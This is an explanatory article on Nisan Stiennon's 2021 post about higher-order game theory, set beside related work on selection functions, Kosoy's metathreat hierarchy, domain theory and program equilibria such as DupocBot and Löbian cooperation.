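# Higher-order game theory: Nisan Stiennon's 2021 post and selection-function models of agents

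## The post, its author and two theories with one name

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what other people choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* defines a game as a finite set of players, each with a finite set of actions and a utility function that ranks the possible outcomes by that player's preferences. The numbers a utility function assigns to outcomes are the player's payoffs.

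Two proposals for extending this picture go by the name "higher-order game theory". Nisan Stiennon, a mathematician, sketched one in a short online post in 2021, as a way to model agents that reason about each other's reasoning. The other comes from the computer scientists Jules Hedges and Paulo Oliva and several economists, who wanted a more general way than a table of payoffs to describe a player's goals. Their theory is older, and Stiennon does not use it.

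### The post and its author

Nisan Stiennon published *My take on higher-order game theory* on 30 November 2021 on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in the theory of rational agents. The forum lists it as a five-minute read under the account name Nisan. Stiennon calls the post a work in progress, warns that it needs a good deal of technical work to become a rigorous theory, and claims no big idea beyond those in an earlier post by a writer known as Diffractor.

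That earlier post is *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory* by Diffractor, who is Alex Appel. Diffractor and Vanessa signed *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, a series of posts on a mathematical framework for agents whose hypotheses are too simple to describe the world exactly. Filan (2021), interviewing Vanessa Kosoy about it on the podcast AXRP, names her co-author as Alex Appel. Appel offered the "Confusions" post as a rough draft of problems that had resisted solution, so Stiennon was revising unfinished work. Stiennon describes his own contribution as a shift of emphasis towards Kosoy's "metathreat" approach, in which players choose rules for reacting to each other and then rules for choosing such rules, and towards nondeterminism, meaning that the model can leave open which of several consistent outcomes occurs.

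Stiennon also promised a sequel. The account's three later posts up to October 2024 are about other things.

Stiennon earned a doctorate in algebraic topology at Stanford in 2013, worked at Google and then on OpenAI's alignment team, and moved to game theory in 2021, according to the Future of Life Institute's biographical page, *Nisan Stiennon*. The page lists Andrew Critch as his adviser at the University of California, Berkeley, but Critch did not write the post.

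Stiennon had funding from the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that works to prevent suffering on a very large scale, above all from advanced AI. According to its *CLR Fund* page, the Center paid him 81,000 US dollars on 28 May 2021 for a year's research into what it means for two agents to cooperate. He proposed to prove theorems in open-source game theory, the study of games whose players are programs that can read each other's source code. He planned to use domain theory, a branch of mathematics that treats computation as successive approximation, and reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. The fund's managers thought the question was central to their agenda but were unsure whether these were the best methods for it. Both methods appear in the technical notes at the end of the post, where Stiennon also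 thanks the Center for its support.

### Two meanings of "higher-order"

Stiennon describes his subject as "the study of agents thinking about agents thinking about agents". For example, suppose two drivers are heading straight at each other, and each can swerve or keep going. One kind of driver predicts what the other will do and picks the best response. A driver who knows that the opponent works this way can do better by resolving to keep going, since the opponent will foresee this and swerve. The second driver considers one more level of the opponent's reasoning than the first. Stiennon's "order" counts these levels, starting at order 0, where an agent is simply an action.

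This is close to an established usage. "Higher-order information" is a long-standing term in epistemic game theory, which studies what players know and believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the term means a player's beliefs concern other players' choices and information, not just a passive environment. Stiennon's agents have beliefs of that kind, but he wants to build the whole agent out of them.

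Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015), in *Higher-Order Game Theory*, took the term "higher-order" from mathematics and computer science, where a higher-order function is one that takes functions as its inputs. For example, a function might assign a salary to each job on offer. "Max" takes that entire function as its input and returns the highest salary, and "argmax" returns the job or jobs that pay it. Both are higher-order functions, and so is integration, which takes a curve and returns an area. Hedges and colleagues model a player as a selection function, a higher-order function that takes in how outcomes depend on the player's options and returns the options the player might choose.

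In this theory, "higher-order" describes the mathematical type of a decision rule. It doesn't mean that agents reason about each other's thoughts, and nobody in the job example does. An agent with no opponent can still have a selection function.

The two senses of "higher-order" overlap in one respect. Stiennon represents an agent of order 1 as a function from beliefs about the opponent's action to behaviour. An agent of order 2 has beliefs about agents of order 1, so it takes information about functions as its input and would count as higher-order for Hedges and Oliva too. But its input describes how the opponent responds, whereas a selection function's input gives the consequences of the player's own options and need not include how they come about.

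The shared name is confusing in practice because both theories have a following on LessWrong. Cleo Nardo's *game theory without argmax part 1*, posted there, uses "higher-order game theory" for the Hedges and Oliva programme and presents it as an attempt to rebuild game theory without utility functions. Stiennon's post keeps utility functions and never mentions selection functions.

Stiennon also doesn't mention embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about and are computed within it. Kosoy, explaining the idea to Filan, contrasts it with the classical picture in reinforcement learning, which reduces an agent to an input channel and an output channel with no physical world around them. An embedded agent has to fit its beliefs inside its own finite machinery, and Kosoy points out that it cannot have a perfect model of itself, because it might do the opposite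 of what it is told it will do. Two agents that predict each other face a similar difficulty. Stiennon assumes at the outset that his agents have accurate beliefs about their opponents, and says it doesn't matter whether those beliefs come from past experience or from reading the opponents' source code and thinking about it. The post doesn't mention source code anywhere else, which is a little surprising given what the grant was for.

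### Three games and their equilibria

Stiennon illustrates his ideas with the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Matching Pennies, but gives no payoff tables. The payoffs below are one conventional choice. Each cell lists the payoff of the player who chooses the row, then that of the player who chooses the column.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player can cooperate or defect:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
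|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is an action that gives a player the highest expected payoff under a given belief about the opponent. Here, defecting is always the best response, because it earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game.

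Mutual defection is also a poor result because it is not Pareto-optimal. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no other outcome is better for one player and no worse for the rest, and mutual cooperation gives each player 2 instead of 1. The other three outcomes are Pareto-optimal, including the two lopsided ones. Any move away from 3, 0, for example, lowers the row player's payoff. Pareto-optimality is therefore a weak standard, since an outcome can meet it while one player gets nothing.

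Players may also randomise. A mixed action is a probability distribution over actions, such as "cooperate with probability 0.7, otherwise defect", and its value to a player is the probability-weighted average payoff. If the row player cooperates with probability p and the column player, independently, with probability q, the row player's expected payoff in this table is 1 + 2q − p. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. A player who could raise the opponent's probability of cooperating by cooperating more would come out ahead if the gain of 2q exceeded the loss of p. Stiennon uses the break-even point, q = p/2, in his discussion of the game.

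Chicken is the game of the two drivers:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The best response now depends on what the opponent does. Going straight is best against a driver who swerves (1 instead of 0), and swerving is best against a driver who goes straight (−1 instead of −10). If neither driver randomizes, there are two Nash equilibria, and in each of them one driver goes straight and the other swerves. Both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium, because either could gain by going straight, but it is Pareto-optimal, as is every other outcome except the crash.

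There is a third equilibrium, in mixed actions. If the opponent goes straight with probability p, swerving yields −p on average. Going straight yields 1 with probability 1 − p and −10 with probability p, an average of 1 − 11p. The two averages are equal at p = 0.1, where any mixture of the two actions is a best response. So if each driver goes straight with probability 0.1, neither can gain by changing alone.

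Neither driver does well, though. They crash one time in a hundred, and each expects −0.1, less than the 0 they would get by both swerving. The probability of driving straight is also odd for a theory of choice, because each driver's own reasons do not single it out; it is the value that leaves the *other* driver indifferent. If the crash were ten times worse, at −100, the same calculation would give a probability of 0.01.

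Matching Pennies is a game of pure conflict. Each player shows one side of a coin. The player called Even, who chooses the row, wins if the two sides match, and Odd wins if they differ:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Every outcome is Pareto-optimal, since one player can gain only if the other loses. No cell is a Nash equilibrium, since in each one the loser would rather have shown the other side. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/2. If Odd shows heads with probability q, Even's expected payoff is 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails, and these are equal only at q = 1/2. The same calculation with the roles exchanged gives Even's probability. Each player's expected payoff is then 0.

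The game also shows why fixed points matter to both theories. A fixed point is an input that a function returns unchanged. The best-response function takes a pair of actions and replaces each with the best response to the other. If both players start with heads, Even, who wants to match, keeps heads, and Odd switches to tails. Then Even switches to tails, Odd switches back to heads, and Even switches back to heads. This four-step loop passes through all four pairs of definite actions, so none of them is a fixed point. Appel opens the "Confusions" post with this loop.

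With mixed actions, the game does have a fixed point. A player whose opponent shows heads half the time has many best responses, so the function has to return a set of mixed actions for each player, and a fixed point is a pair of mixed actions that belongs to its own set of responses. The pair in which both players show heads with probability 1/2 is then a fixed point. A theorem of the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that games like these have at least one fixed point, but Appel notes that applying the function repeatedly is not guaranteed to find one.

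A game may have several fixed points. Chicken has three, which are its Nash equilibria, and the definition of a fixed point doesn't favour any of them. Stiennon's model applies the same idea to beliefs rather than actions. Two agents of equal order hold a pair of beliefs about each other that their own responses confirm.

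## How to define agents of each order and play them against each other

Stiennon's model builds the agents of each order out of the agents one order below. An agent of order 0 is an action, so the set of these agents, A₀, is the set of actions: swerve and straight in Chicken, for example. Write ΔX for the set of probability distributions over a set X, and [X → Y] for the set of functions from X to Y. ΔA₀ is then the set of mixed actions, and the rule for every higher order is

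Aₙ₊₁ = [ΔAₙ → ΔAₙ]

An agent of order 1 is a function that takes a belief about the opponent's action and returns a mixed action. Examples include the best responder, "always swerve", which ignores its input, and "cooperate exactly as often as the opponent does".

An order-2 agent takes a belief about which order-1 agent it faces and returns an order-1 agent, possibly chosen at random, to play in its place. *My take on higher-order game theory* calls this replacement a successor. For example, an order-2 driver who expects to meet a best responder might choose "always go straight" as its successor. The successor then receives a belief about what the opponent will do, so in effect the order-2 agent gets two inputs in turn, first how the opponent reacts and then what it does.

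### How two agents play

Take two agents of order n+1, called a and b. They play as follows:

1. Find two distributions over Aₙ, called c and d, such that c = a(d) and d = b(c). Here d is what the first agent believes about the second agent's successor, and c is what the second believes about the first's. The equations say that each agent, given its belief, does what the other expects.
2. Draw the first agent's successor from c and the second agent's from d.
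3. Repeat both steps with the successors, which are one order lower, until they are actions. Then read off the payoffs.

The pair (c, d) is a fixed point. There may be several, and Stiennon doesn't say which occurs. He averages the first player's payoff over the random draws and then takes the minimum over the fixed points, which gives a lower bound on that player's expected payoff.

When two best responders of order 1 play Chicken, the fixed points are the three Nash equilibria. These are worth 1, −1 and −0.1 to the first player, whose guarantee is therefore −1. A driver who always swerves has the same guarantee, because the worst outcome is that the other driver goes straight. By this measure, a driver gains nothing by predicting the opponent. The measure is rather pessimistic, though, because it assigns −1 to each driver when no fixed point gives −1 to both.

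"Always go straight" does better against a best responder. The only fixed point is then that the best responder swerves, which is worth 1.

The procedure covers only agents of equal order, and Stiennon's remarks about agents who outwit opponents one order below them are informal. One natural way to extend the procedure to agents of different orders is to treat an agent of order n as an agent of order n+1 that chooses the original agent as its successor, whatever it believes. For example, the action "straight" becomes the agent "always go straight". The calculations below use this method.

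### The 51% commitment

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates with probability p gets 1 + 2q − p, where q is the opponent's probability of cooperating. Mutual defection gives 1, so cooperating with probability p does better if it raises q above p/2. A best responder of order 1 can't use this because it takes the opponent's action as given, but agents of higher orders can.

Stiennon's example is an agent of order 3 that commits to cooperating with 51% of the opponent's probability of cooperating, so that p = 0.51q. Suppose the opponent has order 2 and picks whatever pays best. Then play goes like this:

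- The agent of order 3 appoints a successor of order 2, which appoints the 51% rule regardless of its own beliefs.
- The opponent works out that cooperating with probability q against this rule yields 1 + 2(0.51q) − q, or 1 + 0.02q. This is highest at q = 1, so the opponent appoints "always cooperate".
- The 51% rule and "always cooperate" have a single fixed point, with q = 1 and p = 0.51. The committed player gets 2.49 and the opponent gets 1.02.

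This outcome is Pareto-optimal, but very lopsided. Compared with mutual defection, one player gains 1.49 and the other gains 0.02.

Committing to any fraction f above one half also works. The opponent gets 1 + (2f − 1)q, so full cooperation is the opponent's best choice. The committed player then gets 3 − f, which increases as f gets smaller. At exactly one half the opponent is indifferent, and below it the opponent defects. There is therefore no best commitment, because any f above one half can be improved by moving it closer to one half. The commitment also works only if the opponent gives in. If both players adopt the 51% rule, then p = 0.51q and q = 0.51p, and the only solution is that both defect.

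### Why the order-2 optimiser only reaches a Nash equilibrium against itself

Stiennon writes the order-2 agent that always plays the best response as

a₂(d₁)(d₀) = argmax over c₀ of E[u(c₀, d₁(c₀))]

Here d₁ is the agent's belief about the order-1 opponent, and d₁(c₀) is the mixed action that opponent would play in response to c₀. The agent works out the opponent's response to each mixed action it could play itself, then picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Against a best responder in Chicken, it picks straight.

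The belief d₀ is on the left of the formula but not on the right, so the successor ignores the belief it receives about the opponent's action. Every successor this agent appoints therefore plays one fixed mixed action.

When the agent plays a copy of itself, each faces a successor that will do the same thing whatever c₀ is, so there is no reaction to exploit. Maximising against a fixed mixed action means playing a best response to it, and two mixed actions that are best responses to each other form a Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents defect and get 1 each. In Chicken, the guarantee is again −1.

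Stiennon says himself that this agent reaches a Nash equilibrium against itself. His summary table, however, has a better result at order 2:

| Order | Beliefs about the opponent | Behaviour | Result between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Maximin (the action with the best worst case) | Maximin |
| 1 | Order 0 | Best response | Nash equilibrium |
| 2 | Order 1 | Optimise | Pareto optimum |

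The last entry in the table assumes a different agent, which Stiennon promised to construct in a sequel. That agent would play the best response to any agent of order 1 and reach a Pareto-optimal outcome against itself. Stiennon's later posts, up to October 2024, do not construct it, so they do not establish the Pareto optimum listed in the table.

The promise may still be achievable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, take the order-1 rule "cooperate with probability 0.49 + 0.51q", where q is the other player's probability of cooperating. A player who cooperates with probability p against this rule gets 1.98 + 0.02p, so full cooperation is the best response. If both players use the rule, the only fixed point is full cooperation by both. An order-2 agent could therefore answer this rule with the same rule, get the best payoff available against it, and reach 2, 2 with a copy of itself. But the agent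 must also respond well to "always defect". If it does so by appointing "always defect", mutual defection is also a fixed point, and the minimum payoff over fixed points is again 1. A successful construction would have to eliminate that bad fixed point and those like it in other games.

### Ties, jumps and missing fixed points

Sometimes there is no fixed point, so the procedure fails at its first step. Suppose that in Matching Pennies, Even shows heads whenever the two sides look equally good. With this rule, Even always shows a definite side, and Odd has a definite reply. The players are then back in the loop of definite actions, which has no fixed point.

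There is no fixed point here because Even's rule jumps from tails to heads the moment Odd's probability of heads reaches one half. Appel points out in *Confusions re* that two rules that respond continuously to each other's mixed actions always have a fixed point, whatever the players are trying to achieve.

Stiennon replies that no real agent could follow such a rule. A computer that receives a probability digit by digit reads 0.5000… and can't rule out that a later digit will make one side the better choice, so it keeps reading digits and never acts. He suggests that some other process, such as tiny errors in the beliefs, then makes Even show each side half the time. That is plausible, but he doesn't model that process.

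The order-2 optimiser has the same problem because it maximises over a continuous range of probabilities. Against a commitment to a fraction f, its best choice is q = 1 if f is slightly above one half and q = 0 if f is slightly below. In a footnote, Stiennon concedes that an exact argmax over a continuous variable isn't computable. He suggests quantilization, which picks at random from the top-ranked share of the options, or best-of-k sampling, which draws k options at random and keeps the best.

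Neither method removes the jump in this example. An agent that picks at random from the top tenth of its options chooses q between 0.9 and 1 when f is just above one half, and between 0 and 0.1 when f is just below.

Higher-order agents also have to work out fixed points themselves, because they need to know what a possible successor would earn. Stiennon isn't sure that they can do this continuously, and thinks it may take a reflective oracle. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows that his doubt is justified. Suppose an agent considers appointing a successor that cooperates exactly as often as the opponent does, and let p be the probability that the successor cooperates. If the opponent cooperates with probability 0.99p, the only fixed point is mutual defection, worth 1. If the opponent cooperates with probability 0.01 + 0.99p, the only fixed point is mutual cooperation, worth 2. So raising the opponent's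 probability of cooperating by one percentage point at every p moves the successor's payoff from 1 to 2.

### What domains are for

Stiennon wants every space in the model to be a domain, a kind of ordered set that can represent unfinished computations. *Finite-valuation approximable structures* (Chen, Kou and Lyu, 2026) describes the basic idea as ordering partial objects by information, so that x ≤ y means that y contains at least the information in x. An agent that is still waiting for digits has produced no information, so its output is the lowest element of the order.

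The spaces must at least be directed complete partial orders (dcpos), in which any collection of compatible, growing approximations has a limit. The functions between them must be Scott-continuous, meaning that more information in the input never leads to less information in the output, and the output at a limit is the limit of the outputs along the way. The rule "show heads if the probability is exactly one half" is not Scott-continuous for an agent that reads the probability digit by digit, because no finite number of digits can establish that it is exactly one half.

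Two of Stiennon's footnotes use the ordering to repair the definitions. One makes A₀ the collection of non-empty sets of actions, so that an agent can express indifference by returning "heads or tails", which carries less information than "heads". The other relaxes the fixed-point equations so that the belief c must contain at least as much information as a(d), instead of equalling it. Both beliefs must also be maximal, meaning that no information can be added to them.

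This handles Matching Pennies without appealing to tiny errors. When one player shows heads half the time, the other's rule leaves the choice open, so any mixed action is compatible with it. The pair in which both show heads half the time therefore qualifies. No other pair does, because if either player favors one side, the other's rule requires a definite reply. Stiennon hopes that Kakutani's theorem will show that such pairs exist in general, but says this depends on how he defines Δ.

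### Agents of infinite order

Domains also matter for the top of the hierarchy. Stiennon sees the maximin agent of order 0 as an approximation of the best responder of order 1, which in turn approximates the optimiser of order 2. He expects standard methods to extend this sequence to an agent of infinite order that subsumes all the finite-order best responses. Its type would satisfy

A∞ = [ΔA∞ → ΔA∞]

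so that agents of infinite order have beliefs about agents of their own kind, and the hierarchy stops there.

With ordinary sets and all functions, this equation has no useful solution. A set with two or more elements has more functions than elements, so the right-hand side is too large, and only a set with a single agent would fit. Programming languages have the same problem with data types that refer to themselves. Grodin (2023), in *Recursive Types via Domain Theory*, notes that not all such types can be sets, but that they can be interpreted using domain theory. Domain theory allows only Scott-continuous functions, which are few enough for the two sides of the equation to match.

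A commenter on the post asked whether a second infinite tower of agents could be built on top of the first. Mathematicians count past the finite numbers with the ordinals ω, ω+1 and so on, and an agent that assumes its opponent is of infinite order and maximises against it looks like an agent of order ω+1. The second tower would start from that agent.

Stiennon answered that the new agent is not of a higher order. It turns beliefs about infinite-order agents into actions, and since actions already have counterparts among the infinite-order agents, so does the new agent. Dropping Scott continuity would give the whole series of ordinals, but agents of the same order would no longer be guaranteed an equilibrium. He also suggested a compromise in which order ω+1 may respond discontinuously to its beliefs but higher orders may not, and guessed that this might reach ω2, the end of a second tower.

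### Which kind of probability?

For each domain of agents, the model needs a domain of probability distributions over it. Stiennon left open how to construct these, but he thought a construction that Jones and Plotkin published in 1989 "might just work".

The definition of Aₙ₊₁ alternates between forming probability distributions and forming function spaces, so the model needs a class of domains closed under both operations. The Jung–Tix problem is whether such a class exists among the continuous domains, the well-behaved dcpos in which simpler approximations determine every element. *Commutative Monads for Probabilistic Programming Languages* (2021) describes this problem as open. *A Domain-Theoretic Approach to Statistical Programming Languages* (2021) points out that the class of all dcpos does allow both operations. In that class, a useful theorem, that the order of two independent random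 draws doesn't matter, is no longer guaranteed, although the paper finds a way round this.

Chen and colleagues solved the Jung–Tix problem in August 2026 by constructing a class of continuous domains that is closed under both operations. The class contains every finite domain that has a lowest element and in which any elements with a common upper bound have a least upper bound. Stiennon's non-empty sets of actions meet these conditions when the number of actions is finite. The class therefore contains A₀, ΔA₀, A₁ and every later finite order. In October, Xi, Shen and Zhao (2026) proved in *Probabilistic Powerdomains of Pointed FS-Domains Are FS-Domains* that a larger standard class is also closed under probability, which Chen and colleagues had left open.

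So the finite orders now have sound foundations, which they lacked when Stiennon wrote. The infinite order still needs an embedding of each order in the next that respects the information ordering, and the post doesn't provide one. Stiennon also suspected that ΔX would have to contain sets of distributions rather than single ones, so that the choice of fixed point could be left open.

Nardo, commenting on the post, proposed choosing the fixed point with the highest entropy, the one that spreads probability most evenly. Here a function maps each state to a distribution over next states, and a fixed point is a distribution over states that the function leaves unchanged. There may be many fixed points, but a mixture of two is also a fixed point, and its entropy is higher than the average of their entropies, so only one can have the maximum. A variant picks the fixed point closest to some prior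 distribution.

The uniqueness argument fails for Stiennon's agents because mixing two fixed points need not give a third. Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. If we mix them equally, each driver goes straight half the time, and the best response to that is to swerve. The rule still selects an equilibrium in Chicken, the mixed one, which is worth −0.1 to each driver.

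Nardo raised a different objection. Suppose a coin showing heads moves to heads or tails with equal probability, and a coin showing tails always stays on tails. Each step halves the probability of heads, so the only distribution that stays unchanged is certain tails. A cruder rule, which accepts any state that can lead back to itself, accepts both heads and tails. Nardo had hoped that the two rules would agree on which states are possible.

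Nardo instead suggested using convex sets of distributions, which contain every mixture of their members, and treating larger sets as less informative. Stiennon replied that also weakening the definition of a fixed point from an equation to an inequality gives a least fixed point, which commits the agents to no more than their rules require.

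## What to do when neither agent reasons one level above the other

Appel's "Confusions" post defines levels of reasoning that work well when one player is a level ahead of the other but fail when neither is. Stiennon's fixed points are one way to handle that case. Vanessa Kosoy proposed another in 2015, and open-source game theory has a third, in which people submit programs that read each other's code.

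### Appel's levels and the commitment race

Let A₀ and B₀ be the two players' sets of actions. A player at level 1 sees the opponent's action and reacts, so A₁ = [B₀ → A₀]. Above that, Appel's rule is

Aₙ₊₂ = [Bₙ₊₁ → Aₙ]

and the same with A and B exchanged. A strategy takes in the opponent's strategy from one level below and returns one of the player's own strategies from two levels below. The first four levels, leaving randomisation aside, are:

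| Level | Type | What the player does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A₀ | Acts | Go straight |
| 1 | [B₀ → A₀] | Reacts to an action | Swerve if the other driver goes straight |
| 2 | [B₁ → A₀] | Plans against a reaction | Go straight, because the other driver will react by swerving |
| 3 | [B₂ → A₁] | Chooses a reaction as an incentive | Promise a planner to copy whatever it does |

Suppose a level-3 player meets a level-2 planner in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The level-3 player looks at the planner and picks the reaction "copy". The planner looks at that reaction, sees that cooperating will earn 2 and defecting 1, and cooperates. The level-3 player then copies the planner and cooperates too. Each step supplies the input for the next, so the players reach a pair of actions without solving for a fixed point.

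Copying is also the level-3 player's best choice here. Without randomisation, the player has only three other possible reactions. It gets 0 if it always cooperates or does the opposite of the planner's move, because the planner then defects, and it gets 1 if it always defects.

Incentives can also be threats. Appel adds a third action to the game, a nuclear strike, which leads to by far the worst outcome for both players. A level-3 player can now commit to striking if the planner defects and to defecting if it cooperates. If the planner gives in and cooperates, it gets 0 and the player who made the threat gets 3. Level-4 reasoning means deciding to be a planner that doesn't give in to such threats, so that nobody has a reason to make them. Appel thinks people reach this level quite naturally.

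When two planners meet, each needs the other's reaction as its input, but neither has one to offer. Appel considers giving each player two strategies, one at each of two neighbouring levels, but then play can be resolved in two ways. In Chicken, suppose each driver has a planner and a best responder. The driver whose planner faces the other's best responder goes straight, but the definitions don't determine which driver that is.

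If both planners assume they are ahead, both commit to going straight, and they crash for −10 each. If each tries to work out the other's level and reason one level higher, two identical agents never finish reasoning. This is the commitment race, in which each agent gains by committing first but both do badly if both commit. A third player makes the problem worse, because even a player who is one level above both opponents can only move first, which leaves the other two facing each other as equals.

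### Kosoy's metathreat hierarchy

*Superrationality in arbitrary games* (Kosoy 2015) lets two agents at the same level react to each other indefinitely. At level 1 of its metathreat hierarchy, each player chooses a reaction rule, which takes the opponent's action and the results of m coin flips and returns an action. Starting from any pair of actions, both players repeatedly apply their rules to get a new pair. This process is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The players' actions are drawn from its stationary distribution, the distribution over pairs that another round of reactions leaves unchanged.

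A chain can have several stationary distributions. For example, two players who copy each other's last action will cooperate forever or defect forever, depending on where they start. Kosoy therefore allows only rules that have at least one action they might return whatever the opponent did. The chain can then move from any pair of actions to one particular pair in a single step, so its stationary distribution is unique. This condition excludes pure copying, which never responds to cooperation and defection with the same action.

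With two coin flips, a player can come close to copying the other player's move. The player answers cooperation with cooperation, and answers defection with cooperation only if both coins land heads, which has probability 1/4. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma use this forgiving rule. From mutual defection, both forgive with probability 1/16, exactly one does with probability 6/16, and neither does with probability 9/16. Once both cooperate, they keep cooperating. The stationary distribution therefore assigns probability 1 to mutual cooperation, and each player gets 2.

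Neither player can gain by switching to another rule. Against an opponent who cooperates with probability q in the long run, the forgiving player cooperates with probability 1/4 + 3q/4. The opponent's payoff is then 1 + 2(1/4 + 3q/4) − q, or 1.5 + 0.5q, which rises from 1.5 if it always defects to 2 if it always cooperates. If the players had a single coin and forgave half the time, the opponent would get 2 whatever it did, so it would have no incentive to cooperate.

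"Always defect" is in equilibrium with itself at this level too. Kosoy calls that equilibrium unstable, since some rules do just as well against a constant defector and better against other opponents. To exclude it, she has players choose rules at random, giving exponentially less probability to rules with lower expected payoffs. She then lowers to zero a "temperature", a notion from physics, that controls how much they randomise. Kosoy believed that only one kind of equilibrium survives this in the Prisoner's Dilemma when m is large. In it, players always cooperate in response to cooperation, and cooperate in response to defection with probability 2⁻ᵐ, the smallest nonzero chance that m coins allow. Mutual cooperation would then be the only level-1 outcome. The post is an informal summary and doesn't prove this.

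The result also depends on the sizes of the payoffs. In a comment, Kosoy notes that the forgiving rules are not an equilibrium if mutual cooperation yields less than the average of the two players' payoffs when one cooperates and the other defects. In the table used so far, mutual cooperation yields 2 and that average is 1.5. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator rises from 3 to 5, the average becomes 2.5. Someone playing against an opponent who almost never forgives can then earn about 2.125 by cooperating three quarters of the time, compared with 2 by always cooperating.

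At level 2 the players choose rules for reacting to reaction rules, and the Markov chain runs over pairs of level-1 rules. The same construction extends to higher levels and to any number of players. Kosoy left open whether the outcomes stop changing at high levels and whether they are always Pareto-optimal there.

Like Kosoy's procedure, Stiennon's finds a consistent pair of distributions, draws a pair of lower agents and repeats. But Kosoy's rules respond to an action that has already been drawn, so their response to a mixed action is an average of their responses to definite ones. Together with her restriction, this guarantees a single fixed point. Stiennon's agents may respond to a probability in more complicated ways, and he allows for several fixed points and takes the worst.

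When two pure copiers meet in Stiennon's model, any shared probability of cooperation p is a fixed point worth 1 + p to each player. The guarantee is therefore only 1, although mutual cooperation is worth 2. As in the earlier example of an opponent that almost copies, a tiny error toward cooperation would leave mutual cooperation as the only fixed point, and a tiny error toward defection would leave only mutual defection. Taking the minimum, as Stiennon does, treats copiers as if they erred toward defection. Kosoy allows both kinds of error and relies on the players' incentives to favour forgiveness.

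The two models hardly differ on whether the players' actions are correlated. When two players flip separate coins, Kosoy's level-1 rules produce independent actions, but correlation appears one level up. Suppose each player independently draws either the forgiving rule or "always defect", with equal probability. Both draw the forgiving rule, and so both cooperate, a quarter of the time. Each player cooperates 5/16 of the time overall, so if their actions were independent, both would cooperate less than 10% of the time.

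Two of Stiennon's order-2 agents can appoint successors in this way. He wrote that his framework has no correlated strategies built in, but had a hunch that agents of high enough order could play them anyway. Order 2 is enough for correlated actions, although this example doesn't show that agents can benefit from the correlation.

### Players who submit programs

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes another approach, in which Alice and Bob each submit a computer program that reads the other's source code and then picks an action. Choosing which program to submit is an ordinary game, and a Nash equilibrium of that game is called a program equilibrium. Neither agent has to be a level above the other, because neither has to see the other's choice before making their own. The difficulty is writing programs that halt, since two programs that each begin by running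 the other will run forever.

The simplest solution is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 2, and anyone who submits something else gets at most 1. Unfortunately, two CliqueBots that differ by one character defect against each other. Another weakness, which Kosoy points out, is that a version that cooperates with its copies only with probability p is also in equilibrium with itself. At p = 0.1 each player gets 1.1, and neither can do better by switching alone.

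Oesterheld's ϵGroundedFairBot doesn't need its opponent to have identical code. It immediately cooperates with probability 1%, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies the result. When it plays itself, each call has a 1% chance of ending the chain of simulations, so the chain lasts about a hundred calls on average and always ends in cooperation. Its response to the opponent's action follows Kosoy's forgiving rule, with a forgiveness probability of 1/100. Kosoy's definition assumes the stationary distribution, while this program reaches an action by running code.

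DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", reasons about its opponent instead of running it. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) defines it with a length limit k. The bot checks whether each string of up to k characters is a valid proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Against itself, DupocBot seems to be stuck in a circle, because it cooperates only if it first finds a proof that it cooperates. One might expect the search to fail and both copies to defect. In fact they cooperate when k is large enough. Let s be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot". The argument goes like this:

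1. If s has a proof within the limit, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, so s is true. The proof system can itself prove this, just by examining the code.
2. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that if a system proves "if s is provable, then s is true", it also proves s.
3. So s has a proof, both copies find it, and both cooperate.

The second step uses a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then s". If L is provable, the system can prove both L and that L is provable, so it can prove s. By the first step, s is then true. This shows that if L is provable, then s holds, which is what L means, so we have proved L. L is therefore provable, and s follows.

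Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version that limits proof length. It works because a proof can refer to the number k in about log k symbols, so the argument grows much more slowly than the space available for it.

No opponent can exploit DupocBot. It cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent cooperates, and if the proof system proves only true statements, the opponent does cooperate. Someone who submits a different program against DupocBot therefore gets at most 2, so two DupocBots are a program equilibrium. Unlike CliqueBot, DupocBot can cooperate with programs whose code is very different from its own.

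In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) formalized these results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. About 96,000 of those lines prove that the system can verify its own short proofs without the verification becoming too long. Critch and his co-authors had assumed a stronger version of this.

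The same paper determines what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot, which Critch and colleagues had listed as an open problem. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Its code is DupocBot's with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged throughout. Duclaux and colleagues set up their proof system so that the same exchange turns any proof into another valid proof of equal length. The two programs' searches therefore succeed or fail together, and their actions are always opposite. DupocBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every k.

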